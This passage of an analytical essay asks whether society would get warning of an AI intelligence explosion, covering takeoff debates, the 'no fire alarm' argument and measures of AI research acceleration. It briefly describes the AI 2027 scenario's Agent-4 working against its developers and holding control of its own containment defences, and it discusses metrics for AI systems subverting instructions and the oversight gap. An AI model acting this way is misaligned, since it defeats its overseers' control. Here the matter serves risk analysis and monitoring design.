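| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed of research | Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder, brings the speed to 4 times | The same |
| June 2027 | Research runs at 10 times the speed | The same |
| July 2027 | Work continues on a successor | Agent-3-mini, a weaker version of Agent-3 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 beats every human AI researcher, and the speed is 50 times | Agent-3-mini |
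| October 2027 | Researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against them | News of Agent-4, through a leak |

In the AI 2027 scenario, only the team working on Agent-2, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what the model can do. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-2. Most politicians, academics and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because they have no access to the newest systems and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction.

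Even in this scenario, secrecy explains only part of the failure to act, because the public still sees a great deal. By the end of 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has built AGI. The American government sees Agent-2 in February 2027, long before the leak, but officials keep the project going because they fear losing a race with China.

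*AI 2027* is a story written in April 2025, and its dates are not evidence. In a note added that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The gap between insiders and outsiders depends on whether a company keeps its best system to itself while that system is speeding up research, not on the year in which this happens.

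### The case that the economy would change first

Christiano thinks that weaker versions of a powerful technology come first, and after discussing the essay with Kokotajlo, he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could put a new system to work across the economy in the months or years before anyone built a much better one. In the worked example, this would cut the businesses' delay from five years to two or less.

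Davidson (2023) quantified this view in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured what goes into training an AI system as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. Before reaching AGI, developers would build many systems that could do economic work and speed up research. Sarma and colleagues report that in many versions of his model, the world is already very different when AI reaches the full human level.

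This is a good reason to expect useful AI before AGI, but Davidson measured AI's ability, not its adoption. His three years give a company time to replace its software, but leave little time to rebuild factories or change the law on medical liability. Forecasters who expect a gradual takeoff usually assume that adoption keeps up with capability, while those who expect a rapid one think it could fall behind. A participant in an online discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* pointed out that reasons to expect little economic effect from AI are not reasons to expect a sudden takeoff. AI could improve gradually while the economy hardly responded.

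The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that adoption will be slow and draw a reassuring conclusion. In slides based on their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. On catastrophic risk, he thinks there is work to do but society is on track. He recommends making society more resilient and helping useful AI spread.

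They distinguish invention from adoption. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell uses law firms as an example. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when firms across the profession adopt the tool. On the technology publisher O'Reilly's site, Narayanan explains that diffusion depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new business models. He complains that forecasters pay too much attention to the AI companies and too little to the businesses that have to use their products. He doesn't regard recursive self-improvement as an exception.

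If AI is adopted slowly, any harm that depends on adoption will also take time to arrive. An AI system can't mismanage a power grid until a grid operator puts it in charge. Operators will test it first, regulators will ask for evidence, and early failures will make other operators more careful. On this view, the delay gives society time to learn, and AI could cause a catastrophe only after much more innovation and diffusion.

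Slow diffusion offers less protection against harms that don't require the victim to adopt AI. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack, and a pathogen designed with AI would infect people who had never used a chatbot. Narayanan is right to recommend resilience against such dangers, but slow diffusion doesn't provide it. An intelligence explosion also needs very little diffusion, because its first stages require adoption only by a handful of AI companies, whose staff are unusually keen to use AI and whose main product is software.

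*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that benchmarks can mislead, that capable systems can be unreliable and that institutions change slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with *AI 2027* and explain why a middle ground is hard to find. One reason is that the two views differ on where the decisive events will take place. Slow adoption elsewhere protects everybody if AI companies are one industry among many, but if the decisive events happen inside those companies, it mainly delays when the change shows up in economic statistics.

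### Adoption and productivity

When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence in early 2026, adoption of AI looked fast, but the results for individual tasks had not yet appeared in aggregate economic statistics. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet a study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024.

The task-level results were uneven. Consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on problems within its abilities, but did substantially worse on problems outside them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about what later systems can do, but it is still a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

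The journalist Derek Thompson points out that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. He also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet's claim that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision. But supervised AI could do most of the work in some jobs, and a count of fully automated jobs would not include those jobs.

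The reported effects are much larger inside the AI companies. Anthropic's engineers, for example, claimed a fourfold gain. One would expect this gap if AI changes its developers' work first, though the METR trial is a reason to distrust such reports.

Both sides predicted weak aggregate effects, Narayanan and Kapoor because organisations change slowly, and Kokotajlo because growth comes late. Economists have seen similar delays with earlier technologies. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. One of Kokotajlo's readers quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who note that a major new technology may at first *reduce* output and employment while businesses pay for the restructuring. The absence of visible economic change is therefore weak evidence against rapid progress in AI. It isn't evidence for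 rapid progress either, since a technology that never amounted to much would also have little effect on economic statistics.

The historical delays may not apply to AI. Companies can distribute software over the internet almost at once, and a capable enough system could help its users solve the problems that slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues give both as reasons to be cautious about the comparison with electricity. If AI does spread faster for these reasons, its economic effects will give more warning than those of past technologies did.

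### A fast takeoff inside one company

Economic statistics fail most completely when a takeoff is short and one company keeps it to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue in 2026. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so doubling that revenue would raise world output by less than 0.04 percent. If all of the company's roughly 3,000 employees lost their jobs to AI, national employment figures would not visibly change. If a company used its best system only for research, its revenue might not rise at all.

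Such secrecy is expensive, because a company earns nothing from systems it doesn't sell and its research still needs money for chips. Rivals would also be selling weaker systems. In *AI 2027*, competing American companies release models in July that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. An attentive outsider would see the state of the art as it was six months earlier and could guess that the leader was further ahead, but would probably underestimate the gap, because most of the acceleration happens within those six months.

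Narayanan's objection also applies here, since even a very capable system has little power over the outside world while it stays in a data centre. But it may not need wide adoption to gain that power. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain gives Agent-4 control of its own cybersecurity because no human expert is as good at it and the company fears Chinese hackers. This sensible decision by one company gives the system power over the defences meant to contain it. To cause a catastrophe, the system would still need a way to act outside the company, such as hacking or advising officials who trust it. Slow adoption elsewhere would help only if that route depended on many businesses cooperating.

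### A slow loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improves gradually, nothing is kept secret, and AI systems make no coordinated attempt to seize power.

They begin with the reasons these institutions serve people. People exert some of their influence deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Much of the rest comes from institutions' need for people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Most people have money because businesses need their work, and that money gives businesses a reason to produce what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

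If AI does the work, these forms of dependence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can become less responsive to them. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

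A remedy in one area can move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on the government for that income and it no longer relies on taxing them.

In this case, output would be falsely reassuring as well as slow to show the change. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and labour receives 60 of them. If output triples while labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, labour still receives 60 units. Growth looks strong and total pay has not fallen, but workers' share of the economy has shrunk by two-thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have less and less say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

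If thousands of companies and ministries each handed a few more decisions to AI every year, it would be hard to say when the process passed the point of no return. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) distinguishes gradual loss of control from other dangers partly by its lack of a single responsible agent or defining event.

The process would still leave measurable signs. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They would also measure how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a fall to 20 percent would be extraordinary, and official statistics would record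 it. It would be harder to decide how far the share may fall before somebody has to act, especially while living standards are rising.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would put up with it. He objects that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. Societies reflect on what is happening to them, and people who lose work or status organise. Their beliefs can have large effects even when they are mistaken, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that the expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. People would then recognise the danger early, and their reaction might itself do much of the damage.

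His criticism exposes a weakness in a scenario that depends on decades without effective resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect businesses that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they think governments with AI-run security forces could predict and suppress unrest. Both replies are more convincing for the later stages than for the early ones, when strikes and tax revolts are still powerful because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. People could understand exactly what was happening and still organise too late, after those needs had gone.

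## Why evidence may fail to produce agreement

Public evidence of a danger can go unused in several ways. Some people understand the danger but organise too late. Others may never notice the evidence, because they don't read test results or don't know what the results mean. Some will notice it but not believe that it points to danger. These failures have different remedies. Clearer measurements could help people who haven't noticed the evidence, but they would do little for a government that is already convinced and fears falling behind a rival.

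The best-known argument that evidence won't produce agreement comes from Yudkowsky, who claimed in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety. He took them to be waiting for some later event that would show AGI was near and make it acceptable to start. His case against waiting has four steps:

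1. When people see an ambiguous sign of danger, they hesitate because they would look foolish if it turned out to be harmless. They mistake this reluctance for doubt about the danger.
2. A fire alarm ends the hesitation by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it too, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing.
3. No development short of AGI itself will do this for AI, because experts will always be able to dispute what it means.
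4. People who put off acting until an alarm sounds will therefore wait until it is too late to help much.

The second step is meant to explain why people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door. Smoke is better evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He argued that if doubt about the fire were holding people back, they should hesitate even more over the alarm.

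Yudkowsky suggested a similar test for AI. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, but feels that this is too uncertain to act on, should imagine that everybody else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier, he concluded, uncertainty about the date was never the obstacle. The test is less decisive than he thought, because other people's agreement can be a good reason to change the decision. Agreement is some evidence that the odds are right, and it makes many policies more effective, since a company that slows down alone may achieve very little.

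Most of the essay defends the third step. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one in Chicago. Yudkowsky argued that if people at the centre of a project could be so wrong, outsiders will do worse. The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, but everyone else judges how close it is from their own knowledge.

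He also thought that AI researchers rely too much on how hard their own work feels. It will always feel hard, even as their tools improve, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy. He asked online how old the field's abilities would have to be for one graduate today to match them all in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

At one conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

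Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence was a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Those asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation* gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years. He concluded that the researchers had no real model of future progress. A milder explanation is that the second group had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, which may have pushed their last answer further into the future. But forecasts that shift by 77 years depending on how the question is asked can't serve as an alarm.

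The historical examples are weaker. Yudkowsky chose two cases in which the forecasters were wrong, and he did not count how often such forecasts are right. It may also be reasonable for a forecast of the time remaining never to get shorter. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on insights that arrive that unpredictably, even an ideal forecaster would give no warning. AI progress since 2017 has looked more predictable, because several measures of ability have followed fairly steady trends.

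Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for some sober researchers to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away, but he expected others to keep objecting even in the last months before it arrived. That part of the forecast has held up well so far. In 2025 the head of OpenAI announced that takeoff had started, and in 2026 Klainerman was still arguing that no takeoff was happening.

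### The smoke-filled room

The claim that people hide their alarm from one another comes from an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Latané and Darley (1968) gave students a questionnaire, then let what looked like smoke into the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 percent reported the smoke |
| Three students who knew nothing about the experiment | Somebody reported it in 3 of 8 groups |
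| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 percent reported it |

In the five groups that did nothing, the students stayed where they were even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three students in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did in only 38 percent. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 76 percent, but even 76 percent is far below 98.

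It is less clear why the students stayed. Yudkowsky emphasises embarrassment. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which each student sees that the others look calm and concludes that the smoke is harmless. Students who stayed reportedly said they hadn't thought it was smoke from a fire. In the case of AI, an embarrassed expert already suspects the danger and needs a socially safe way to act, whereas one reassured by calm colleagues doesn't believe in the danger and would need better evidence or a colleague who looks worried.

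The same two psychologists found a further cause in Darley and Latané (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students overheard what seemed to be an epileptic seizure, believing either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four other people could. Those who thought others were listening were slower to report it. They couldn't see the other listeners, so calm faces could not have reassured them. The psychologists concluded that these students felt less personally responsible. Governments could also be slow to act, even without embarrassment or doubt, if each expects another to deal with the problem.

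Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations of the smoke experiment and thought the effect was blatant, though he allowed that it might not hold up. According to the podcast Skeptoid, the press announced in 2019 that researchers had debunked the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. The researchers had observed real conflicts in public places and found that large groups of bystanders nearly always help.

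This finding is easier to reconcile with the laboratory results than the headlines implied. If a person alone helps 75 percent of the time, and each member of a crowd of ten helps only 20 percent of the time, at least one of the ten will still help in 89 percent of cases. This arithmetic can't explain the smoke experiment, where whole groups did worse than one person, but the smoke was harder to interpret than a fight. Evidence about AI is usually ambiguous too, so the smoke experiment is probably the better comparison.

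The students also had only minutes to respond to an unfamiliar situation, while AI researchers have years to argue and can publish their reasons. Governments employ people to look for threats, and those people don't look foolish when they report one. But a researcher has more to lose by looking foolish in front of colleagues than a student does in front of strangers.

There is some direct evidence that embarrassment matters in AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers at universities and AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading company said that academics feel they can't discuss it for fear of losing funding, whereas the leaders of AI companies encourage such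 conversations. So embarrassment seems to be an obstacle in some workplaces, but the companies removed it without waiting for an alarm.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She tentatively accepts its claim that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms solve this problem or that people need an alarm before they act.

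Grace's first evidence is that people often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a vest. Grace also describes a 1979 fire in a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had been unwilling to leave before they finished their meals. She treats this example with caution because the alarm may have come too late to help.

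Grace thinks that alarms, when they work, do so in several ways. They wake people who are asleep and make a noise unpleasant enough to drive people outside. In schools and student residences, an authority requires everyone to leave. An alarm also gives a cautious person a reason to get up and look around that is easier to defend than a private feeling that something smells wrong. None of this requires everyone to become convinced at the same moment, so partial alarms can help too. Someone worried about AI in 2021 could point to a language model that wrote code, or to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world.

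In Grace's account, concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. The group then becomes more or less worried depending on what that person finds. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. People who speak up early accept some ridicule and make it easier for the next person to speak.

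She supports this with dangers that people took seriously before the evidence was conclusive:

- A few scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although some colleagues opposed them to the end.
- In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several national bans followed. Smaller groups of researchers had already been worried enough to investigate.
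- During the Covid pandemic, concern rose and fell in waves, and people acted with very different degrees of caution without ever reaching agreement.

Of the cases she considers, the bombing of Hiroshima comes closest to a single alarm, because the whole world could recognise the danger of nuclear weapons together. Even then, it was unclear what response would correspond to leaving the building.

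These cases are a good answer to Yudkowsky's fourth step. People can act without universal agreement, and some usually do. But Grace drew the cases from what she happened to know and was looking for examples of caution, so we can't use them to estimate how often concern grows too slowly. The speed of the danger also matters. Ozone researchers could spend years persuading governments because the damage built up slowly. The same process might be far too slow for a ten-month takeoff, and Grace admits that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

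Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. A smoke detector goes off because somebody chose in advance how much smoke should trigger it, and people know how to respond because they have practised. Writing such a rule long before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened. An institution with enough authority could likewise decide that a certain AI test result requires a certain response. Grace thinks a public warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than any technical achievement was, because a respected person took responsibility for the judgment. On this view, AI has no fire alarm because nobody has set one up, and the alarm need not come from future AI systems.

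### Successes that stop counting as intelligence

A built alarm may fail because people change their minds about what a test measures once a machine passes it. AI researchers have long complained that others stop calling something AI as soon as a computer can do it. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people decided that it didn't.

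Yudkowsky partly defends this reaction. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be ones that need less than people thought. Deep Blue's victory was mostly evidence that a computer can play chess with methods that are useless for anything else. He took the success of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. But nobody could disprove the claim that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

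Changing a test can therefore be honest, but it becomes a way of avoiding the evidence if each success leads only to a harder test and never to a different forecast. The online explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists five milestones that many people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI: chess, Go, the Turing test (passing for a person in conversation), creating art and driving cars. According to the explainer, machines have since reached all five, and most people did not take any of them as the sign. It adds that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because public awareness rose and AI safety received much more attention afterwards.

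The forecast about Winograd schemas in Yudkowsky's own essay narrowly held for its two years. The best published result was around 70 percent in 2017, and by the end of 2019 language models were getting about 90 percent right. The dishwasher forecast also held. Companies have since filmed robots handling dishes, but these films are poor evidence of how many plates a robot would break in a year.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI, that no AI system could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. By 2026, chatbots routinely held sensible conversations, and language models had drafted RAND's report on AGI forecasting, which staff then checked. Sceptics now raise other objections, such as that AI systems lack new ideas or good research judgment. Yudkowsky predicted this shift, but it would also happen if AGI were still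 decades away and the earlier tests really had been too easy. The shift supports his claim that people will keep disagreeing, but does little to show which side is right.

### Researchers on an intelligence explosion

The International Mathematical Olympiad was an unusually clear test because Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet years earlier on how AI would do at it. In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard. Field and colleagues held their interviews that August and September, so the interviews show what researchers thought soon afterwards.

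Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry or non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical obstacles such as limited computing power or data. At least 11 people therefore had doubts about explosive growth and still considered the automation of AI research one of the gravest risks.

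This shows that people can worry without being convinced. However, the figures are a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, and most people they invited did not take part. One researcher developed the categories alone, and a language model sorted some of the answers. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all.

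The sharpest disagreement was between researchers at companies and those at universities. Most participants at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path from better coding systems to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. Company researchers are closer to the evidence, but they may not judge it neutrally. Participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join AI companies, and that the companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

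Such a division can persist even if everyone reasons well and nobody is swayed by embarrassment or bad faith. Suppose a company researcher starts with a 50 percent probability of an intelligence explosion and an academic starts with 2 percent. They then see a result that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one is not. The researcher should move to 83 percent and the academic to about 9 percent, so the gap between them grows from 48 percentage points to 74. The academic would need three independent results of this strength in total to pass 50 percent, and a short takeoff could end before they arrive.

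When Field and colleagues asked what would change participants' minds, many gave concrete answers. Eight mentioned coding ability, such as a system that writes 10,000 correct lines of code. Others would watch for AI that works alone on tasks lasting 40 hours, makes researchers ten times as productive or invents a better training method that still works on large models. One thought skill at judging research ideas would be the most important sign. These answers count against Yudkowsky's suspicion that such opinions rest on no model. They also support his prediction that different people would name different signs, because no milestone came up in even half of the interviews.

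Agreeing on a single threshold would also be difficult because, as one participant, a forecaster, pointed out, the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for. A test score is easy to check, but a company could reach it without any acceleration, or automate its research while the score stayed below the line. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but officials would struggle to decide whether a system had reached it. Participants disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and many of the doubters preferred rules that would make companies disclose more. Of the 20 participants who said clearly whether they expected companies to keep research-capable systems to themselves, half did. In that case, outsiders might never see the evidence they had agreed to act on.

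The company researchers are a test of the fire alarm argument, because they seem to have the common knowledge Yudkowsky thought was missing. All of them reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, and some said their leaders raised the worries themselves. Yet their employers kept trying to automate AI research. Some staff may be acting on their concern by working on safety, and more alarmed people may have left or never joined. Still, removing embarrassment was evidently not enough to stop the work. Unlike a person who leaves a burning building, a company that stops its own research is still exposed to whatever its competitors build.

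## Early warning from inside the AI companies

The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named many different signs of an intelligence explosion, but most would appear first inside an AI company. Outsiders will get a warning only if companies measure the right things and share the results.

A good warning indicator changes before the danger arrives and is hard to game, so a company can't easily move the number without changing what it measures. Outsiders should also be able to check it, because the company that holds the data may be selling the model, raising money or trying to avoid regulation. Every measure now in use falls short on at least one of these criteria, and those closest to the research are usually the hardest to check.

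### The measures in use

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs, and uses this as its difficulty rating. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the tasks range from single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

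The time horizon is a leading indicator, because a developer can test a model before using it for research, and outsiders can test any model on sale. But the tests cannot measure it precisely once a model can complete nearly all of the longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The time horizon is therefore least precise for the most capable models, which are the ones people most need to know about.

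An index such as Epoch's lasts longer, because it can include harder tests as models master the old ones. But it still favours work that a computer can mark, and a developer can raise its score by training for the kinds of question in the tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that current tests mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and choosing ideas. They treat test scores as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research, and other data are needed to find out whether it is doing so.

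One such figure is the share of code that AI writes, which Google's parent company put at 50 percent for new code in early 2026. The share is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much faster research is going, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. It also changes least when the effect may be largest. A rise from 90 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts the share that people write to a tenth of what it was. A company can also raise the figure by accepting longer programs from its AI systems.

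Staff surveys cover more of the work, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's trial with experienced programmers showed. For an August 2025 study, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and held long interviews with 53. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the engineers could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks. Anthropic gave results from another staff survey in a later system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Heavy users reported a median productivity gain of two times and a mean of over three, which suggests that a few people reported much larger gains than the rest. Commenters in *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted the numbers because people judge their own productivity poorly.

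The acceleration factor, the current pace of progress divided by an earlier pace, comes closest to measuring what people want to know. But a company can calculate it only after the progress has happened, and only with scores for its unreleased models.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking fourteen measures together because each is weak alone. Some require no testing of the models. For example, if AI is replacing researchers, a growing share of the research budget should go to chips instead of salaries, and the number of researchers should stop rising in step with the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues think a company could fairly easily record its number of researchers, its use of computing power and the share of its research spending that goes to capital. Outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources.

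Several other metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A company could record how its researchers spend their time, which actions its AI systems may take without permission, how often those systems take part in high-stakes decisions, and how often they try to subvert their instructions. It could also recheck old work and count the errors reviewers missed. If AI systems are making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in their work, research may be getting faster because people have stopped checking it. Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research, which a single acceleration factor can't show.

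They accept that companies will regard some of this as commercially sensitive. They suggest that companies report those figures confidentially to auditors or governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure the acceleration directly. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

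METR described its access as unprecedented. Anthropic shared figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the acceleration, and its forecasts for future models.

Before looking at this evidence, METR had reasons to expect no large acceleration. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to speed up a whole company's progress. Afterwards, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

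The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

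Unreleased models make a large difference to estimates of how much Anthropic's AI development has sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

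METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps them as an assistant. AI makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

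METR also looked for bottlenecks that could slow or stop an intelligence explosion. It found no significant limit on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. This is one of the weaker findings, because METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and says it isn't confident in its latest view. Readers can't check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

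Anthropic also made many other redactions. Under the agreement, it could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than METR thinks it should.

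### What "twice as fast" means

Several numbers for Anthropic's acceleration were in circulation by mid-November, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's later estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate from index scores, including newer unreleased models |
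| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included all developers |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgment of the pace in October 2026 |
| 1.7 | The AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up due to AI alone |
| 12 | The average gain in their own productivity that Anthropic's staff reported |

An acceleration factor of 2 means that the models are improving twice as fast, not that they are twice as good. Among the models METR has tested, each five-point increase on the Epoch index has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. If a company's score used to rise by ten points a year, the time horizon would have doubled twice in a year, a fourfold increase. At twice the pace, the score rises by twenty points a year and the time horizon grows sixteenfold, if the same relation still holds for models this capable.

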